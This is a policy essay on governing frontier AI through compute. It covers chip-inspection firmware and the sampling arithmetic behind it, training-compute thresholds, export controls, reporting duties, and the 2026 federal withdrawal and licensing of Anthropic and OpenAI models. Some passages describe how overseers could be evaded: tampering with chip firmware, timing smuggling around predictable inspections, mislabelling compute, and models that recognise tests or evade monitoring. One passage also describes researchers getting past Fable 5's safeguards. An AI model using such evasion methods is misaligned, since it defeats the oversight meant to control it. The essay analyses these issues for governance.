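### How inspectors could catch a hidden training run

For the firmware, FLI pointed to a design by Yonadav Shavit of Harvard University. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a DeepMind language model, proposed a way for governments to verify that nobody had secretly broken a rule on large training runs. It has three parts:

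1. On the chip, firmware copies the piece of the model in the chip's memory at random moments. The company keeps the copy. The firmware records a hash, a short code computed from the copy, so the company cannot later substitute a different one.
2. In the data centre, the company keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors check that this transcript would really have produced the recorded copies. They can then see how much compute the run used and, if the rule concerns it, what data went in.
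3. In the supply chain, governments track every advanced chip from the factory onwards. Inspectors then know how many chips a company owns and can pick some at random to examine.

Shavit's scheme does less than FLI's description of it implies. FLI wanted chips that could "alert regulators". Shavit thought that remote reports might deter most companies, but that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip could defeat its firmware. Inspectors would therefore have to examine chips in person for signs of tampering, and would normally find a forbidden training run some weeks after it ended. To stop a run before it finished, they would need to set a lower limit and sample chips continuously.

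Inspectors would not need to examine many chips. Suppose a rule forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a company with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips secretly trains a model with twice that amount. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so completing the forbidden second half in 30 days would take at least 38,600 chips. If each chip records a copy every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will hold evidence (1 − *e*⁻³ ≈ 0.95), or about 36.7% of all the company's chips. An inspector who examines *n* random chips finds no evidence with probability 0.633ⁿ, which falls below 10% at six chips.

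Smaller runs are much harder to find, because fewer chips hold any evidence. The table uses the same assumptions.

| Limit on training compute | Chips busy in the forbidden half | Chips to inspect that month for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 38,600 | 6 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,860 | 62 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 386 | 627 |

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to police training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world. If there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021 to check that countries were not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

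The technical problems were harder. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Scientists use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish that work from AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt. Checking a transcript by repeating the whole training run would take as much computation as the original, and the results would not match exactly. Nvidia had used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips, so the basic mechanism was realistic. But Shavit presented the design with a list of unsolved problems, and FLI recommended it to governments less than a month later.

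### How much computing a model takes

Any rule of this kind needs a number. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where tokens are the words and word fragments into which developers split text. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations.

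OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this took 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly the figure Shavit used. In the policy paper, the Future of Life Institute cited an estimate that GPT-4 took 7,000% more compute than GPT-3, or 71 times as much. That is about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to Epoch's later estimate.

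A regulator can also use the hardware to estimate how long a training run would take. Chips never reach their maximum speed in training, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. If 25,000 chips each perform an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, together they perform 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP then takes 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

| Training run | Compute | Time on 25,000 chips |
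|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP | 9 hours |
| GPT-4, by the estimate FLI used | 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 26 days |
| A run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 116 days |

At $2 per chip per hour, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million. Very few companies could afford that in 2023, so a threshold at that level would have exempted almost everyone.

### Export controls came first

In October 2022, five months before the pause letter, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. These controls therefore did not result from FLI's work, and the policy paper mainly describes their gaps. The controls did not cover training inside the United States, and they left Chinese companies free to rent computing power abroad, which some were already doing.

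The US government later changed the controls repeatedly. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have required licences to export advanced chips to most of the world and restricted exports of the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models.

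The withdrawn rule was probably the closest the US government came to making access to computing power conditional. But its conditions concerned where the chips were going and how secure they would be there, so an American company training a dangerous model in the United States would not have needed a licence for its chips.

### The duty to report

Executive Order 14110 was the first federal measure to apply to domestic training runs. It directed the Commerce Department to collect information from any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies had to describe their training activities, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was lower, at 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences, because a small specialised model might still help someone design a pathogen.

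The order also required anyone with a cluster of connected computers in one data centre, theoretically capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, to report its location and total computing power. Reaching that threshold takes about 50,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. The 25,000 chips in the example above would have fallen below it, so their owner would not have had to report the cluster. The developer would still have had to report the model, because those chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under four months.

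President Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence and demand information from companies. Critics thought it was a stretch to use a law meant for securing military supplies to supervise commercial software. The Biden administration could answer that a model able to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks was plainly relevant to national defence. But the power to demand information did not allow the president to forbid training, and Congress had passed no AI law that did.

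In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun to collect reports. That September the department proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports on current training runs and those planned for the next six months. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and it has apparently not revived the proposal.

The threshold was about five times GPT-4's estimated compute, so it was aimed at the next generation of models. No model released while the order was in effect is known to have crossed it. The government learned something about companies' plans, but the public never saw the reports, so the order's practical effect is hard to judge.

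Reporting would have been a reasonable first step towards what FLI wanted, because a government cannot attach conditions to training runs it does not know about. But it is a much weaker duty than the one FLI proposed. Once Larch had told the Commerce Department that it was training a large model, the order would have let it carry on even if its safety tests went badly. FLI's proposal would have required Larch to assess the risks before it could get the chips. It would also have put the burden on suppliers, who could refuse to provide the chips, whereas the order only let the government read Larch's report.

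### Cloud customers and chip locations

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to check whether customers were foreign, verify the identities of those who were, and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would also have let the department bar particular foreign customers. The proposal comes close to FLI's know-your-customer recommendation, but President Trump had already ordered the identity checks in January 2021. Because the rule relied on emergency powers against foreign threats, it did not cover American customers' training runs. The department has apparently never finalized it.

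Congress has tried to address the same gap through export law. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control foreign access to advanced chips over the internet, just as it controls exports of the chips. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, but the Senate had apparently not passed it by early December.

The Chip Security Act, which members of both chambers introduced in May 2025, would address smuggling by requiring a way to confirm where exported AI chips are, through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. Because nothing travels faster than light, a chip that answers a trusted computer's signal within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer than it is.

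The industry and its largest company seem to disagree about whether this would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia has publicly opposed kill switches and back doors in chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. That objection is stronger against firmware that inspects a training run than against a signal that only shows where a chip is.

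The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, pointed out that the bill allows "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. A smuggler who knows the date can move or return chips in time. Shavit's small samples also depend on random selection. The Commerce Department could choose a different method and skip inspections altogether, and it would have up to a year after the law passed before it had to require any security mechanism.

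In November 2026, senators were considering three chip-security bills, including the Chip Security Act, for the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Negotiators expected to publish the final text in December. Even if it includes the Chip Security Act, the law will reveal only the location of chips sent abroad, so nobody could use it to learn what a chip in the United States is computing.

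### Does compute still show which models are powerful?

New evidence from Anthropic suggests that the link between training compute and capability has weakened considerably since 2023. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) added that outsiders had usually overestimated the figures. Anthropic later clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training on text (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

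A reporting duty set at 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed most of the year's models from Anthropic, one of the two or three leading companies. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill uses the same threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on the threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

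The main reason is better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer needs only a sixth as much compute to reach the same capability twelve months later. As Epoch AI describes, such estimates combine the trend in models' capabilities with data on their training compute to separate the effect of better software from that of more hardware. The estimates are uncertain, so the table also shows a slower rate. The table starts with a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train when a law takes effect.

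| Years after the law takes effect | Compute for the same capability, improving sixfold a year | Improving threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

At the faster rate, by late 2026 a developer would need little more compute than GPT-3 used to match a model that would have met the order's threshold in 2023. That estimate is probably too extreme, because some improvements work only in very large models. But even at the slower rate, an equally capable model would fall below the threshold within a year unless the threshold were updated.

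Kaplan's essay also gives figures for three versions of Claude Sonnet, numbered 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. They had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The gains came largely from reinforcement learning, which also uses compute that a rule on total training compute would count. The comparison shows that regulators should not rely on pretraining alone, but it does not show that compute is irrelevant.

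Smaller training runs also make inspection harder. backslashN thought the disclosure was "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, because an unmonitored group might soon be able to collect enough compute for a dangerous model. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed and that a pause therefore could not last as long. The sampling table above supports them, since inspectors must examine about ten times as many chips if the dangerous models take a tenth of the compute.

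Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, was less alarmed. Kaplan's statement covers "most" Claude models, so the strongest may have used more computing power. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0, one of the company's most capable models, took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that a developer with the newest methods would still need about 10²⁶ to match it. If these estimates are right, inspectors could still find a secret attempt to build the best model. An attempt to reproduce last year's best model would be much harder to find, and that model may be dangerous too.

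### Lower thresholds, capability tests and rules on companies

Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026, according to IT之家. It had described 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models. The EU's AI Act already uses 10²⁵. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's own models, because he believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors.

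Lowering the threshold once helps only briefly. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a tenfold reduction makes up for about 15 months of progress (log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.3 years). If they improve threefold a year, it makes up for about 25 months. Each reduction also affects smaller developers, since at $2 per chip per hour a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs only about $14 million. A regulator could revise the threshold every year, as Executive Order 14110 allowed the Commerce Department to do. But if the threshold keeps falling, the rule will eventually cover universities and start-ups whose models are far behind the frontier.

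A law could instead apply to any model with certain test results, however much computing power its training used. Test results are closer than computing power to what legislators care about. Anthropic proposes to combine tests of what a finished model can do with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and FLI wanted the assessment done before a developer got the chips. Developers could test a model at intervals during training, but it might already be dangerous by the time it produced those results, and it might also recognise the test.

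Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which a company can forecast fairly well before training a model. Each company would agree not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but warned that limiting pretraining alone could encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Companies also measure loss on different collections of text, so a regulator could not directly compare their figures.

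The third approach is to regulate companies instead of models. Most Claude models stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP, but Anthropic's spending on computing grew about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At the price used above, that quarter's spending would pay for about 70 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Much of the spending goes to serving customers, and much of the rest goes to experiments that never become a released model. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Compute has become a poor measure of a single model, but it is still a good way to identify which companies can build a frontier model.

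SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same figure as in the 2026 House discussion draft. Revenue is easy to check, but a revenue threshold would not cover a laboratory with billions from investors and no products. A threshold based on a company's total computing power would.

Dean and Larsen (2026) go further in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposing that each company record all its computing in chip-hours, along with its purpose, and publish the totals. In their example, a limit on research to improve capabilities reduces its share of a company's compute from 66% to 20%, leaving more for customers and safety work. The obvious way to cheat is to label research as something else. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not verify a slowdown if companies tried hard to evade it, but they think stricter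 auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

Such a limit depends on what counts as capabilities research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because wrongly exempting something that speeds up AI does more damage than wrongly including something that does not. They say that counting everything a company does would be simplest and hardest to cheat, but they accept a more complicated definition because counting everything would remove any incentive to move computing power towards safety.

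Of the three approaches, rules on companies seem the most likely to stay effective. Better algorithms let a company train a given model with less compute, but leading companies have used the compute they save for more research, so they remain easy to identify. These rules would not stop an unknown group from copying an older model cheaply. To prevent that, governments would still need something like FLI's customer checks and chip tracking, which also become less effective as the number of chips required falls.

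The US government adopted a weaker version of FLI's recommendation on computing power, the reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. A 2024 proposal would require cloud companies to check their customers, and a bill that could still become law in December 2026 would require location checks on exported chips. The recommendation's central condition, that a company must assess the risks before it gets the computing power to train a powerful model, has only been raised.

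## A national AI agency and licences for powerful models

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted every country to have an agency with power over advanced AI, and by October 2023 it also wanted the US government to license powerful models. Congress has created neither an agency nor a licensing system. But in June 2026, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of one of its models. Observers on the left and the right concluded that the United States had begun to license AI without passing a law.

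### The agency FLI wanted

FLI's third recommendation was a national AI agency, which it argued would bring expertise together in one place and reduce the risk of a patchwork of rules. It cited Britain's Office for Artificial Intelligence and the EU's planned AI Board as examples, and hoped that an international body would eventually coordinate such agencies. Neither example had the powers FLI wanted. The British office was a policy unit inside a ministry, and the European board would mainly advise national regulators and help them work together.

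FLI took the agency's powers from a blueprint that the economist Anton Korinek published at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in December 2021. The agency would follow public developments in AI and set a threshold for the systems it oversees. If Larch, the invented company from the earlier examples, were developing a model that crossed this threshold, the agency could order an assessment of how the model would affect different groups, tell Larch what to report, and audit the effects on people's rights and wellbeing. For a model used in biomedical research, auditors would check whether it could help someone create new pathogens. The agency could then use its enforcement powers against any risks it found. It would also publish general lessons so that consumers, workers and other developers knew what problems to look for.

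FLI suggested that the threshold could depend on compute or on whether a system affects a particularly large group of people. A program that chooses what billions of people see on Facebook would meet the second test with far less compute than GPT-4. Korinek wrote his blueprint in response to the Facebook Files, leaked documents about the harm that the company's products did to their users. A new frontier model would pass the compute threshold before anyone used it. An agency responsible for both kinds of system would need different expertise for each.

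FLI was also vague about the agency's enforcement powers. The power to forbid releases would make it close to a licensing body, rather than an ordinary regulator that can only fine companies after something goes wrong.

FLI added to Korinek's list a duty to keep records of AI safety incidents, such as a facial recognition system causing the arrest of an innocent person. It cited the AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, and a database planned under the EU's draft AI Act. The EU database was a poor example because it would register high-risk systems, and the draft covered incident reports in a separate article. Incident records are probably the least controversial part of the recommendation, since they do not stop anyone from building or selling anything.

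### From certification to licences

Licensing is not among FLI's seven recommendations, though certification and the condition on computing power would together have worked much like a licence. The main difference is that an official, rather than a paid auditor, grants a licence. The official has less reason to please Larch, and Larch could normally challenge a refusal in court, but politicians can pressure officials.

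On 25 October 2023, FLI and Encode Justice explicitly called for licences in *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. They addressed it to Chuck Schumer and seven other members of Congress, including Jay Obernolte, who later co-wrote the House discussion draft on audits. They supported a "tiered federal licensing regime" similar to the one Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had outlined the month before. The regime would cover general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrower systems, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would look for bias, discrimination and manipulation, along with loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction.

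The letter added three demands:

1. Congress should create a federal body to run the licensing system, similar to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, with rules for both before and after release that could adapt as AI changed.
2. The United States should lead work on international rules and aim for binding agreements. China should take part, and so should countries that do not develop advanced AI but face its risks.
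3. Lawmakers should give civil society, academics and the public a larger role, so that industry does not dominate the debate.

The highway agency is an odd model for a licensing body. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and the agency steps in afterwards with investigations and recalls. The Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, is much closer to what FLI and Encode Justice described.

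The proposed test for a licence was also very demanding. A developer would have to show that its system was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its potential benefits outweighed its risks. Considering benefits made the test more flexible than the pause letter's standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt". But nobody knew how to show that a general-purpose model was fair in every use its customers might find for it, so a strict official could have refused almost any application.

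### Congress and the licence, 2023 to 2025

When Sam Altman testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee on 16 May 2023, he proposed an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Two days later, Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, introduced a revised bill, extended to cover AI, for a commission to regulate digital platforms. In June the head of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, told the House Science Committee that the country might need a new body "to license AI software".

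Representative Ted Lieu wanted Congress to take advice first. That June, he and colleagues introduced a bill to set up a 20-member commission, with each party choosing half the members. The commission would have recommended how to regulate AI, including whether this required a new agency. Congress never passed the bill.

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023 came closest to what FLI wanted. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose" models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would need programmes for managing risks, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants and would monitor the technology and its effects on jobs. It would also keep a public database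 of models and serious incidents, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules. The framework covers most of Korinek's blueprint and FLI's incident records.

The framework did not say how safe a model had to be. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023. IAPP's *US senators to introduce legislation creating licensing regime for advanced AI systems* summarised a Politico report that Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, were also planning a licensing bill. An AI bill the two senators sponsored in April 2024 relied on voluntary standards.

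Hawley and Blumenthal did not introduce their testing bill until September 2025, and by then they had dropped the licence. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), developers would have to take part in federal tests before deploying a model, but they could deploy it whatever the results. The Energy Department would run the tests and write a formal report, and developers would have to hand over a model's code, training data and parameters if the Secretary of Energy asked for them.

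A developer that refused to take part would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day. That minimum is about 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing each day in the third quarter of 2026, so a leading company could easily afford it.

The bill defers the question of licences. Within 360 days of its passage, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on certification and licensing, and could suggest a new agency. The department would also prepare options for managing the development of superintelligence, "including potential nationalization".

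To keep the bill up to date, Congress would also have to pass a joint resolution for any new definition. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no further action by June 2026. A draft bill from the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, shares two section headings with this bill, on the duty to take part and on the testing programme, which suggests that she supports the idea too.

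### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The White House responded with an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other partners got it, and some in the industry wanted to cut this to 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order that President Trump signed on 2 June set the limit at 30 days.

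The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out a voluntary process. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to help decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, and the partners use the model to make critical infrastructure more secure. The public may get access later than the partners.

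The order states that this part of it does not authorise a mandatory licence. Just Security, an online law and security journal, pointed out that President Trump would have needed an existing statute, which the order did not invoke, or a new law from Congress to require one. The order is also much narrower than FLI and Encode Justice wanted, since its tests cover hacking but not bias, biological weapons or loss of control.

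### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, and Anthropic offered it to the public.

Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to both models, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter included no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

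The Commerce Department has not published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 its most likely basis. That law lets the department privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used this power to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never so broadly. Export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order could apply to users in the United States.

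Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained the cause of the withdrawal. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and the government has not published its side. But if Anthropic's tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not protect anyone from the technique Amazon had reported.

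Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also refused harmless requests from programmers more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The public got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, technical staff to work with its evaluators, and computing power for its tests.

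### GPT-5.6

Before Anthropic's models were available again, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the government's first such request to an American AI company before a launch. On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to about 20 government-approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The administration decided on customers case by case, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) said its criteria were unclear.

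OpenAI agreed to the limits but disliked them. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. It also said that complying was the quickest way to a broader release. The administration cleared the model for a wide launch on 8 July, twelve days after the preview began.

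In early August the administration finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but decided not to publish it.

### Licensing without a licensing law

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, thinks all this amounts to licensing in practice. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) asked which models the secret framework covers, who has been able to see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

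Conner had made the main argument in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He wrote that no single step created a licence, but the administration now sets the standards for a new model and decides who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI could in theory have refused the request about GPT-5.6. But the government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market, and Conner argued that the threat of similar action made the programme voluntary in name only.

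Commentators with quite different politics agreed that the US now had a form of licensing in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, called the June order an involuntary system of approval in practice. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw the treatment of OpenAI as a sign that Anthropic was not a special case. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, called the government's action the worst version of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after the model's release.

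Conner's description fits June and July 2026 well. How far it applies to later models is less clear, because the framework is secret and both known cases fall within a single month. No leading company has openly refused a request, so nobody knows what the government would do if one did.

The table compares the administration's practice with the licence that Blumenthal and Hawley outlined.

| | Blumenthal–Hawley outline, 2023 | Federal practice, 2026 |
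|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An independent oversight body | The NSA's director on which models count; White House offices and the Commerce Department on limits |
| Models | General-purpose models such as GPT-4, and high-risk uses | Models above a classified threshold for hacking ability |
| Criteria | Programmes for risk management, testing, data and incident reports | Secret |
| Appeal | Ordinary court review, unless Congress ruled it out | No known procedure |
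| Transparency | A public database of models and incidents | An unpublished framework and private letters |

A federal agency must normally give reasons for refusing a licence, and a judge can overturn an arbitrary decision. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export law from that kind of review, although a company whose model the government has blocked can still argue that the government violated the Constitution. In practice, Anthropic got its models back by negotiating.

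Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out political motives. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use of the company's models. Just Security noted that some people therefore suspected the government of targeting the company. Conner described a different, hypothetical abuse, in which an administration secretly gives its own party, but not the opposition, access to a powerful new model before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under the current arrangement the public might never find out if it did.

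### The case against licences

Opponents of licensing had warned about this kind of power. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail and would concentrate power dangerously. He wanted society to have the means to defend itself, which requires wide access to the technology. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, later argued along similar lines that White House officials who can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, and that these could come to include control over what a model is allowed to output.

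Anthropic's promises to the government in June show how this leverage can work, although the company had been offering early access for nearly two years. The usual reply is that a statute can limit the leverage. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but with mandatory disclosure, review by judges and possibly a congressional veto. These limits would reduce the danger but not remove it, because a company that needs many licences has good reason not to sue the body that issues them.

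A second objection is that licences protect the companies that already dominate the market. If an application cost $10 million in tests, lawyers and staff time, it would take 10% of the budget of a start-up with $100 million, but only 0.1% for a company with $10 billion. Critics were therefore suspicious when Altman asked for licences in 2023.

A tiered system would reduce this problem by exempting smaller models, but the exemption would help less if regulators had to keep lowering the threshold. OpenAI's complaint about the GPT-5.6 process also suggests that large companies do not always welcome official approval, although OpenAI objected to that particular process and still wanted a repeatable one.

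Delaying a model also deprives its users of benefits. If those benefits are worth $20 million a day, a 30-day review costs $600 million. A review that might prevent a $100 billion disaster is worth that cost if it has more than a 0.6% chance of preventing it. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown. The chance that the review prevents the disaster is smaller than the chance that the model is dangerous. A review that misses most problems, or that blocks something attackers can get elsewhere, is much harder to justify.

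Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the hardest case for licensing. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5, add a filter and offer it again, but nobody can do that with a model that people have already copied. A licensing body would have to forbid the open release of a dangerous model in advance or give up controlling it. Supporters of licensing can answer that this would apply only to the most capable models, and that irreversible mistakes call for more caution. Even so, strict licensing could prevent open developers from releasing frontier models.

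It would also have little effect on open models from abroad. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that matched Fable 5 on the reported flaws. The secret framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told AI executives in August that they were considering extending the reviews to open-weight models. That could bind American developers, but a Chinese company has little reason to send its model to the NSA before release.

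American developers might also challenge a licence as a restriction on speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether a model's parameters are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. When Maryland required officials to approve films before cinemas could show them, the Supreme Court ruled that the censor had to decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. FLI and Encode Justice wanted the developer to bear that burden instead, by proving that its system was safe. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left little room for federal regulation of open-weight models.

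The last objection is that officials do not know enough to make these decisions. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Fable 5 case is a good example, because the government withdrew a very widely used product over a technique that gave attackers nothing new. FLI would reply that this is why it wanted an agency, which could build expertise between crises. The federal testing institute already has some expertise, and its researchers examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change. But most of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them. Strict conflict-of-interest rules like those in the Blumenthal–Hawley outline would make an agency more independent but would also make those people harder to hire.

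Most of these objections are stronger against the current arrangement than against a statutory licence. Officials can already hold back a company's model without published criteria or a clear right of appeal. Opponents can reasonably answer that Congress should take this power away from the president instead of making it permanent. But the government would then have no lawful way to stop a dangerous release, which is a serious drawback now that models can find and exploit software flaws better than most experts.

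### The next Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They will probably start by examining the administration's conduct. Several senators have already written to request information about the secret framework, and Conner urged the next Congress to make hearings on it a top priority if the current one would not hold them. Committees can demand documents and question witnesses without the president's agreement.

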